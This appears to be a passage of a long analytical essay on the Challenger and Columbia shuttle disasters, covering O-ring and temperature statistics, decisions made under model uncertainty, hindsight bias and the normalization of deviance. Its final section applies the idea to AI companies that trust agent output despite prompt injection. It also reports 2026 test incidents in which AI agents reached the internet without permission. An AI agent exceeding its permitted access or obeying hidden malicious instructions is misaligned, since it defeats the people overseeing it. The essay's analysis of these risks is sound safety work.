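If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights could have been any seven of the 23. The chance that they would include all four of the coldest is

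7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 = 0.4%,

or about 1 in 250. With the Commission's count of 24 flights, it is about 1 in 300.

For a posterior predictive check, engineers could start with a uniform prior on a constant chance of damage, update it on the 23 flights, and simulate new records. The four coldest flights would all have damage in 1.6% of the simulations. This is higher than 0.4% because some simulated records have more than seven damaged flights in total.

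The result is similar without a dividing line between the four coldest flights and the rest. Such a line could seem cherry-picked, since the gap between 63 and 66°F is obvious only once someone has seen the data. The average temperature was 63.7°F for the damaged flights and 72.1°F for the undamaged ones. If the damage had fallen on seven flights at random, their average would be 63.7°F or lower only about 1 time in 220.

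The misleading U shape depended on one flight, at 75°F in October 1985. Simonoff (1999) points out that hot gas had blown past two of its O-rings without eroding them, whereas every other damaged flight had erosion. A graph of erosion alone would have had no upturn at the warm end. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the six with erosion would be about 1 in 590.

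The pattern had also grown stronger over time.

| Last flight in the record | Flights with known results | Damaged flights | Coldest flights, all damaged | Chance if temperature has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1985 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 2.7% |
| November 1985 | 22 | 6 | 3 | 1.3% |
| January 1986, before Challenger | 23 | 7 | 4 | 0.4% |

To a strict Bayesian, improbable data are a reason to reject a model only if some other hypothesis makes them more probable. One such hypothesis here is that flights below 65°F have one probability of damage and warmer flights have another. With a uniform prior on each probability, this hypothesis makes the record 61 times as probable as a single constant probability does. An observer who gave it a prior of 5%, taken from the catch-all, should now be 76% confident in it.

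That figure is too high, because the observer chose the dividing line to fit the data. If the line could equally well have been at any of ten temperatures, and the other nine explained the record no better than a constant chance, the ratio would fall to 7 and the observer's confidence to 27%. The flight record alone would not convince someone who began with such strong doubts. But Thiokol's laboratory tests had already given its engineers reason to suspect the cold, so a prior of 5% would have been too low.

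### From damage to disaster

Showing that cold increases damage is easier than estimating the risk of a launch at 31°F, far below any launch temperature in the record. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* used the pre-Challenger flights to illustrate how NASA could have estimated that risk. It fitted a curve in which each 10-degree drop multiplied the odds of erosion in a field joint by about 5.5. Leak-test pressure had no statistically significant effect on these joints, although engineers had blamed the test for making holes in the putty.

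At 31°F, the curve gave each joint a 95% chance of erosion on its primary ring, but the 90% interval was 50% to 100%. In earlier flights, gas had blown past 7 of the 24 eroded primary rings in field and nozzle joints. In 2 of those 7 cases, the secondary ring had eroded too. No secondary ring had ever failed, so the flights gave almost no information about how often an eroded one would. If eroded secondary rings failed a quarter of the time, the 90% interval for the chance of losing at least one of the six field joints was 1% to 12%. If they always failed, the interval was about 4% to 40%.

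Dalal and colleagues also analyzed the 23 flights and estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F. Waiting until the joint reached 60°F would have cut the estimate to about 2%. Their distribution for the risk at 31°F had a median of at least 13% and a mean of at least 16%. The mean was higher because the distribution stretched further toward large risks than small ones.

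These analyses came after the accident, when their authors knew which variable to study. Still, none of them needed data from Challenger's last flight.

### Planning for a model that may be wrong

An observer can also allow for a wrong model when deciding what to do. Suppose the safety officer estimates a 2.2% chance of an accident at the next release. The release would earn $5 million, and an accident would cost $100 million. On average, accidents would cost $2.2 million per release, so an officer who trusts the estimate should go ahead.

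A more cautious officer could plan for the worst accident rate that is still reasonably close to the estimate. Robust control, a method economists borrowed from engineering, measures this closeness with KL divergence. The officer sets a limit on the divergence and considers every possible rate within it. An officer who trusts the model less sets a higher limit.

| Limit on the divergence | Worst accident rate considered | Average accident cost | Decision |
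|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | $2.2 million | Release |
| 0.01 | 4.6% | $4.6 million | Release |
| 0.05 | 8.2% | $8.2 million | Hold |

An officer could also use a maxmin rule, which prepares for the worst of the listed hypotheses no matter how improbable it has become. If the worst hypothesis is an accident rate of 10%, the average cost would be $10 million and the officer should hold the release.

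The officer still has to decide how much to distrust the model. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) lets this amount change with experience. Lanzani's decision-maker has several models and fears that the true one is missing. The fear fades if one of the models explains past observations well, and grows with unexplained evidence. In the long run, the decision-maker may trust the models fully, use robust control, or follow a maxmin rule. The outcome depends on how quickly unexplained evidence makes the decision-maker dissatisfied.

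Behavior can also go in cycles, and Lanzani uses such cycles to study monetary policy. A company might go through a similar cycle with its product. Under close supervision, the product behaves as the company's model predicts, so the company relaxes its supervision. Accidents that the model can't explain then lead the company to tighten supervision again, and the model predicts well again.

This kind of caution responds sensibly to surprises, but it offers little protection against a hazard that causes no surprises until it does harm. Twenty uneventful releases fit the safety officer's model well, so the officer's concern would fade just before the company removed supervision. To avoid this, the officer could raise the limit on divergence whenever the company is about to do something new, regardless of the record so far.

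### What a check can't find

A model check has the same limitation, because it can find a mismatch only with data that people already have. If NASA had never launched with the O-rings below 66°F before Challenger, the record would have consisted of the 19 warmer flights. The three with damage averaged 71.7°F and the 16 without damage averaged 72.1°F, so a check for a temperature effect would have found nothing, even though the joint would have been just as dangerous at 31°F.

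A model can be wrong even when its predictions perfectly match the results within the tested conditions, as the inspection team's did. Gelman and Shalizi accept that no model is beyond criticism even if it passes every possible check. To learn how joints behave in the cold, engineers have to test them in the cold, preferably in a laboratory.

The catch-all can make people cautious about untried conditions, but it can also justify permanent alarm. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion instead of $100 million, so that a release worth $5 million makes sense only if the risk is below 0.5%. If the officer always reserves a 1% chance for an accident of some unknown kind, no safety record could justify a release. The same reasoning could also count against delay, which may have unknown dangers of its own. Customers might turn to something worse, for example. Anyone who appeals to unknown dangers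 therefore needs some reason to expect more of them on one side, such as a poor fit with the data, a change in conditions, or a physical mechanism like stiff rubber.

### False alarms and missed hazards

People who check their models also have to decide how much misfit should count as a warning. Suppose NASA had compared O-ring damage with ten unrelated variables at a review, and had investigated any pattern with less than a 5% chance of arising by luck. If none of the variables mattered, NASA would have had a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of 1% would have reduced that chance to 10%.

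But the stricter threshold would also have delayed the warning about temperature. The 5% threshold would have flagged the pattern after the cold launch of January 1985, a year before the accident, and the 1% threshold only after the last flight before Challenger, which landed ten days before the launch.

*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, by an analyst who studied the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles for NASA, presents a framework for choosing such thresholds. The best threshold depends on what people do when they get a warning. If they plot a graph and chill some O-rings in a laboratory, a false alarm costs little, and a threshold of 5% or even higher makes sense. If they ground the fleet each time, false alarms are expensive, and people may learn to ignore them.

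If a response costs F and would prevent a loss of M, it is worth making when the chance that the hazard is real exceeds F/M. A response that costs a thousandth of the loss is worth making at any chance above 1 in 1,000. So a warning that usually proves false can still be worth acting on, even if the responder thinks the hazard is unlikely.

NASA had such a response on the night of the teleconference, because it could wait for warmer weather. By Dalal and colleagues' figures, waiting until the joint reached 60°F would have lowered the risk of a catastrophic joint failure by about 11 percentage points. Waiting was therefore worthwhile unless the harm from the delay exceeded 11% of what NASA stood to lose, which included seven lives. Even if the true reduction was only one percentage point, waiting was worthwhile if that harm was less than 1% of the potential loss.

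## Can normalization of deviance be identified before a disaster?

Researchers published the analyses linking O-ring damage to cold only after the Challenger disaster. Vaughan also wrote her account of how engineers came to accept the danger when everyone already knew about it. People who run a dangerous system now would have to distinguish normalization of deviance from ordinary learning while both still look like success.

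### The skeptical case

People who know how events turned out judge the early signs differently. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, measured this hindsight bias. Students in Jerusalem read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the account. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of four outcomes as what had happened, although three of the four were false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

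| Outcome | Average estimate from students told no outcome | Average estimate from students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events, and the estimate rose in every one. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. The outcome students were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. On a seven-point scale of relevance, those told of a British victory gave an average of 5.8 to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those told of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.1. In a second experiment, students asked to answer as if they didn't know the outcome overestimated what they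 would have known without it.

Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication with 890 participants in 2021 and failed ones in 2024 and 2025. Both failed replications also examined depressive symptoms, so they may not be independent of each other. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports average estimates of 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight, a gap close to the one Fischhoff found.

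Fischhoff accepts that some of this change may be justified, because an outcome is itself evidence. A joint's failure is a good reason to think the joint was weak, but not to think engineers could have known this beforehand.

Studying only disasters causes a separate problem. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 engineering projects end in disaster, and that 9 of those 10 had accepted a series of growing exceptions. The pattern is striking among the disasters, but its value as a warning depends on how many of the other 990 projects also showed it.

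| Harmless projects with the same pattern | Chance of disaster with the pattern | Chance of disaster without it |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of 990 | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 792 of 990 | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Researchers rarely collect cases in which normalization of deviance caused no harm, because nobody appoints a commission to investigate them. Vaughan writes that normalization of deviance may be more common than people imagine, but that researchers know less about the cases that organizations reversed.

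Starbuck and Milliken are more pessimistic, arguing that people may need disasters to halt mistaken progress, because fine-tuning continues until something serious fails. Their argument is too strong for obvious threats, since NASA sometimes stopped shuttle flights for months over problems such as faulty wiring, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). It fits better when the threat is unclear, as with the insulating foam that destroyed Columbia.

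### Foam strikes

Columbia is the hardest case for anyone who hopes the concept can prevent disasters. NASA kept accepting foam strikes for more than six years after Vaughan's book came out in 1996.

The foam covered the shuttle's external tank, which held liquid hydrogen at −423°F, and kept ice from forming on it. The original design rules allowed no debris from the most critical part of the tank. They required the shuttle's heat shield to withstand only trivial impacts, and parts of it were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. But debris damaged the shuttle on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known how much debris to expect. However, NASA had already budgeted for replacing tiles between flights, so repairing the damage looked like ordinary maintenance.

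Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam, shaped by hand, where the tank joined the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this ramp had lost foam seven times. NASA missed two of these losses at the time, and its response to the other five changed over the years.

| Launch | Foam lost from the ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | A piece 19 by 12 inches | Recorded an anomaly, then closed it after repairing the tiles |
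| January 1990 | Part of the ramp | Recorded an anomaly and made vent holes in nearby foam |
| June 1992 | A piece about 26 by 10 inches | One office accepted the risk, and another denied that there was a safety issue |
| October 2002 | A piece 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Ordered a study but recorded no anomaly |
| January 2003 | The piece that struck Columbia's wing | Treated the strike as a maintenance problem during the flight |

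The piece lost in October 2002 gouged a hole three inches deep in the foam on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording this as an anomaly, which would have required managers to resolve the problem or show that it was safe before the next launch. The managers refused and instead asked for a study of the cause by December 5, although the next launch was due on November 10. They later moved the deadline past Columbia's flight as well.

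At the review for the November launch, the tank's manager argued that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. The manager's chart also wrongly listed the ramp's design as unchanged. NASA's safety office put the chance of losing no foam from that area at 99%. One loss in 61 flights, with two ramps on each, would give about that figure. But no one had ever seen the right ramp lose foam, and the calculation left out three earlier losses from the left one. The board found that the left ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures of it, or about 10% of them.

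On January 16, 2003, foam hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch, and engineers saw the strike on film the next day. Once they knew of the strike, the 112 safe flights were the wrong record to consult, because few of them had exposed the shuttle to a large piece of foam. NASA knew of four earlier flights that had lost foam from the ramp. By the rule of succession, four harmless losses give a 1 in 6 chance that the next will be harmful, while 112 harmless flights give only 1 in 114. The rule is crude with so few cases, but four harmless losses could not justify much confidence that the next would also be harmless.

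Before Columbia broke apart during reentry, engineers asked the Defense Department for pictures of its wing. Managers cancelled one request and told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which they could hardly do without seeing the damage. Analysts estimated the damage with a model, exceeding its tested range by a factor of 400.

The board saw a close resemblance to Challenger. NASA had again stretched its experience base, like "an elastic waistband," to include worse damage. Engineers again had to prove that the flight was unsafe, and again fell silent when a manager asked for further comments. Vaughan worked on the board's staff and lists herself as the author of the chapter that compares the accidents, so the resemblance isn't independent support for her theory. But NASA's own records confirm how its classification of the foam changed.

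She also notes that worried engineers had written memo after memo about the O-rings before Challenger, but she found no such trail about foam before Columbia's last flight. An organization that waits for insistent memos could therefore miss normalization of deviance that worries nobody.

### Why the earlier reforms failed

In Vaughan's account, the reforms after Challenger did not address the outside pressures on NASA. The agency replaced managers and rewrote its rules, but the White House and Congress continued to set ambitious goals on tight budgets. NASA created a new safety office but did not give it the direct authority the presidential commission had wanted. Safety staff at each NASA center still got their funding from the programs they checked. Budget cuts later reduced their numbers, and the International Space Station brought back a demanding launch schedule.

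One reform may have made the foam problem worse. After Challenger, NASA began to label familiar problems "in-family" so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention. Foam strikes were familiar, so they got less attention. The reforms also persuaded many employees that NASA had become a different agency, and many of them saw no parallel with Challenger before the board published its findings. Columbia Magazine reports that at a NASA lunch afterward, a woman burst into tears and told Vaughan she couldn't believe they had done this again.

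Vaughan warns that hindsight distorts this history too, because people looking back from Columbia don't see the accidents that the reforms prevented. Columbia shows that a published description of the pattern was not enough to stop it. It is weaker evidence about whether someone looking for the pattern could have found it, since an agency may not apply what a published book describes.

### Warnings with dates

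An outside team found much the same pattern at NASA almost three years before Columbia's last flight. NASA had asked the team to review the whole shuttle program after a pin came out of a main engine in 1999 and ruptured the nozzle. Pins had come out 19 times before without rupturing a nozzle, and the team concluded that this record had led NASA to accept the risk. NASA's *Shuttle Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) blamed "success-engendered safety optimism" and told the program to guard against accepting a risk solely because of past success.

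The team had recognized the habit of mind without a disaster to prompt it. But it had not had time to examine the external tank in depth, and it did not predict the foam accident. According to SpaceNews, NASA said the team fully endorsed further flights once the agency had dealt with the team's immediate recommendations.

Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as chair of NASA's safety advisory panel, gave Congress a more dramatic warning in April 2002. According to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers urged to spend funds to keep shuttle safe* (2002), he said he had "never been as concerned for space shuttle safety." He also said that the next flight, and perhaps many after it, would be safe, so he was not forecasting the accident that happened ten months later. In *Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, he praised the safety of current operations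 and attributed his concern to NASA's short planning horizon. Few people would remember his testimony if the shuttle had retired without another accident.

Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 is better evidence that people can identify a danger in advance, because he named the joint and said that its failure could kill a crew. NASA could have tested such a specific warning in a laboratory. It could also have fired foam at a wing panel before 2003, but didn't. A general warning about optimism can prompt managers to look for such tests, though they can't learn from it which part will fail.

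The count should also include warnings that were not followed by a disaster. After the Columbia disaster, several members of the group that reviewed NASA's return to flight described "persistent cultural symptoms" at the agency, in a statement published by SpaceRef. The shuttle flew until 2011 without losing another crew. Perhaps the symptoms were harmless, or NASA addressed them in time, or it was lucky.

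### Features people could see at the time

Both histories contain features that people could have noticed without hindsight. Each feature also appears in harmless adaptation, so anyone who notices one has to ask a further question to tell whether deviance is being normalized.

| Feature | Harmless example | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| People compare a problem with the last exception instead of the original standard | Airlines flew twin-engine jets up to 120 minutes from an airport before regulators allowed 180 | Has anyone measured how close the new limit is to failure? |
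| People who doubt the system's safety must prove it dangerous | A regulator must show harm before withdrawing an established product | Do present conditions match those in the safety record? |
| A problem gets a milder label without a repair | Engineers downgrade a fault after tests show that it does no damage | What new evidence supports the label? |
| The deadline for explaining a problem moves past the next use | A company postpones a minor repair | Does anyone know the worst that the problem could do? |

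Comparing each new exception with the last one is the feature closest to Vaughan's theory, but it is a poor warning sign by itself, because most standards that improve with experience also change in steps, each starting from the last. The airlines had a measured rate of engine shutdowns to justify the next step, whereas NASA had no measurement of what foam strikes a wing could survive.

Who bears the burden of proof is a more useful warning sign when conditions have changed. If a product has worked for years, it is reasonable to ask a critic for evidence before withdrawing it. In 1986 and 2003, however, the engineers were worried about a temperature and a foam strike outside NASA's experience. NASA expected them to prove the danger because of a safety record that did not cover those conditions.

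Even good features would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 1% of accepted problems are dangerous, and that each feature appears in 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. A problem with one feature then has a 2.9% chance of being dangerous. With all four, the chance rises to 45% if the features occur independently. They probably don't, because an organization in a hurry is likely to show several at once, so the true figure would be lower. A safety office could use the features to choose which problems to test first, but they would be weak evidence that a disaster is coming.

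### Are AI developers normalizing unreliable output?

Johann Rehberger applied the concept to AI companies in December 2025, in advance of a disaster. In the passages that Willison quotes, Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of AI models as reliable and safe although the models don't consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so over time companies lower their guard or stop having people check the output because "it worked last time." They confuse the absence of a successful attack with robust security. Willison thought this argument directly addressed a long-standing worry about prompt injection. His endorsement is an informed opinion, but it doesn't provide data on how companies' practices have changed.

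Such data could support or undermine the claim. Suppose a company stops requiring a person to approve every command its coding agent runs. Rehberger would have a strong case if the company justified this only by the lack of incidents and testers could still hijack the agent as often as before. The case would be weak if hijacking had become much harder, or if the company had limited what a hijacked agent could do. If the company had never required approval, it might be reckless, but it would not have normalized a departure from its own standards.

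An incident-free record is particularly weak evidence of security against attackers because they choose when to attack. A company learns little about its defenses from a million incident-free sessions if nobody tried to attack. It learns much more if testers hide malicious instructions in 100 tasks and the agent obeys them in 20.

The escapes of 2026, which happened after Rehberger wrote, lend some support to the broader concern, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks earlier and let the work continue. But they are weak evidence for Rehberger's specific claim, because they happened during tests and did not result from an attacker's hidden instructions or a customer's trust in the agents' output. OpenAI delayed a large training run in response to the escapes, which bears on Willison's question of whether anyone will care before there is spectacular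 harm.

### The record a test would need

To test a claim like Rehberger's, people need to know what the standard was before anyone relaxed it. Before releasing an agent, a developer could write down which actions need a person's approval, why, and what evidence would justify removing the requirement. For each later exception, it could record the date, the new evidence, and how far the exception departs from both the original standard and the previous exception.

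Writing plans down in advance may not prevent hindsight bias. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Those who had registered their plans beforehand rated their results as no more or less expected than the others did (a correlation of −0.01). But a written standard is useful even if it doesn't reduce the bias, because other people can compare it with what the organization later did.

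The record must include every exception, even harmless ones, and must show where nobody could have seen a problem had there been one. Five of the seven known losses of ramp foam happened on Columbia's flights, probably because cameras captured the ramp more often on those flights. Columbia had carried a suitable camera earlier than most of the fleet, and pictures showed the ramp on 26 of its 28 missions, compared with 14 of Discovery's 30. The board at first suspected that NASA had overlooked an obvious trend.

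Reviewers could then read the files up to each decision, without learning how the case ended, and pick out the cases they consider dangerous. Their choices would show whether people can recognize the pattern before the outcome is known. Vaughan suggests that organizations also employ outside sociologists and anthropologists to study their culture, replacing them every year so that they don't absorb its assumptions.

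Disasters are too rare to provide enough cases for testing whether reviewers can identify normalization of deviance in advance. The space shuttle program had two in 135 flights. A warning that leads to a repair may also look false because nothing happens afterward. It would be better to record whether later tests show that an accepted problem was more dangerous than people had thought. Even if reviewers flagged 18 of 20 such problems, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from 68% to 99%. They would also need to show that they had left most of the harmless ones unflagged.

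NASA began something like this after Columbia. Vaughan describes its plan to have a new engineering and safety center go back to the start of the shuttle program, collect recurring problems that engineers had judged harmless, and check whether those judgments were right. She wondered whether the center would have enough influence to overturn the wrong ones.
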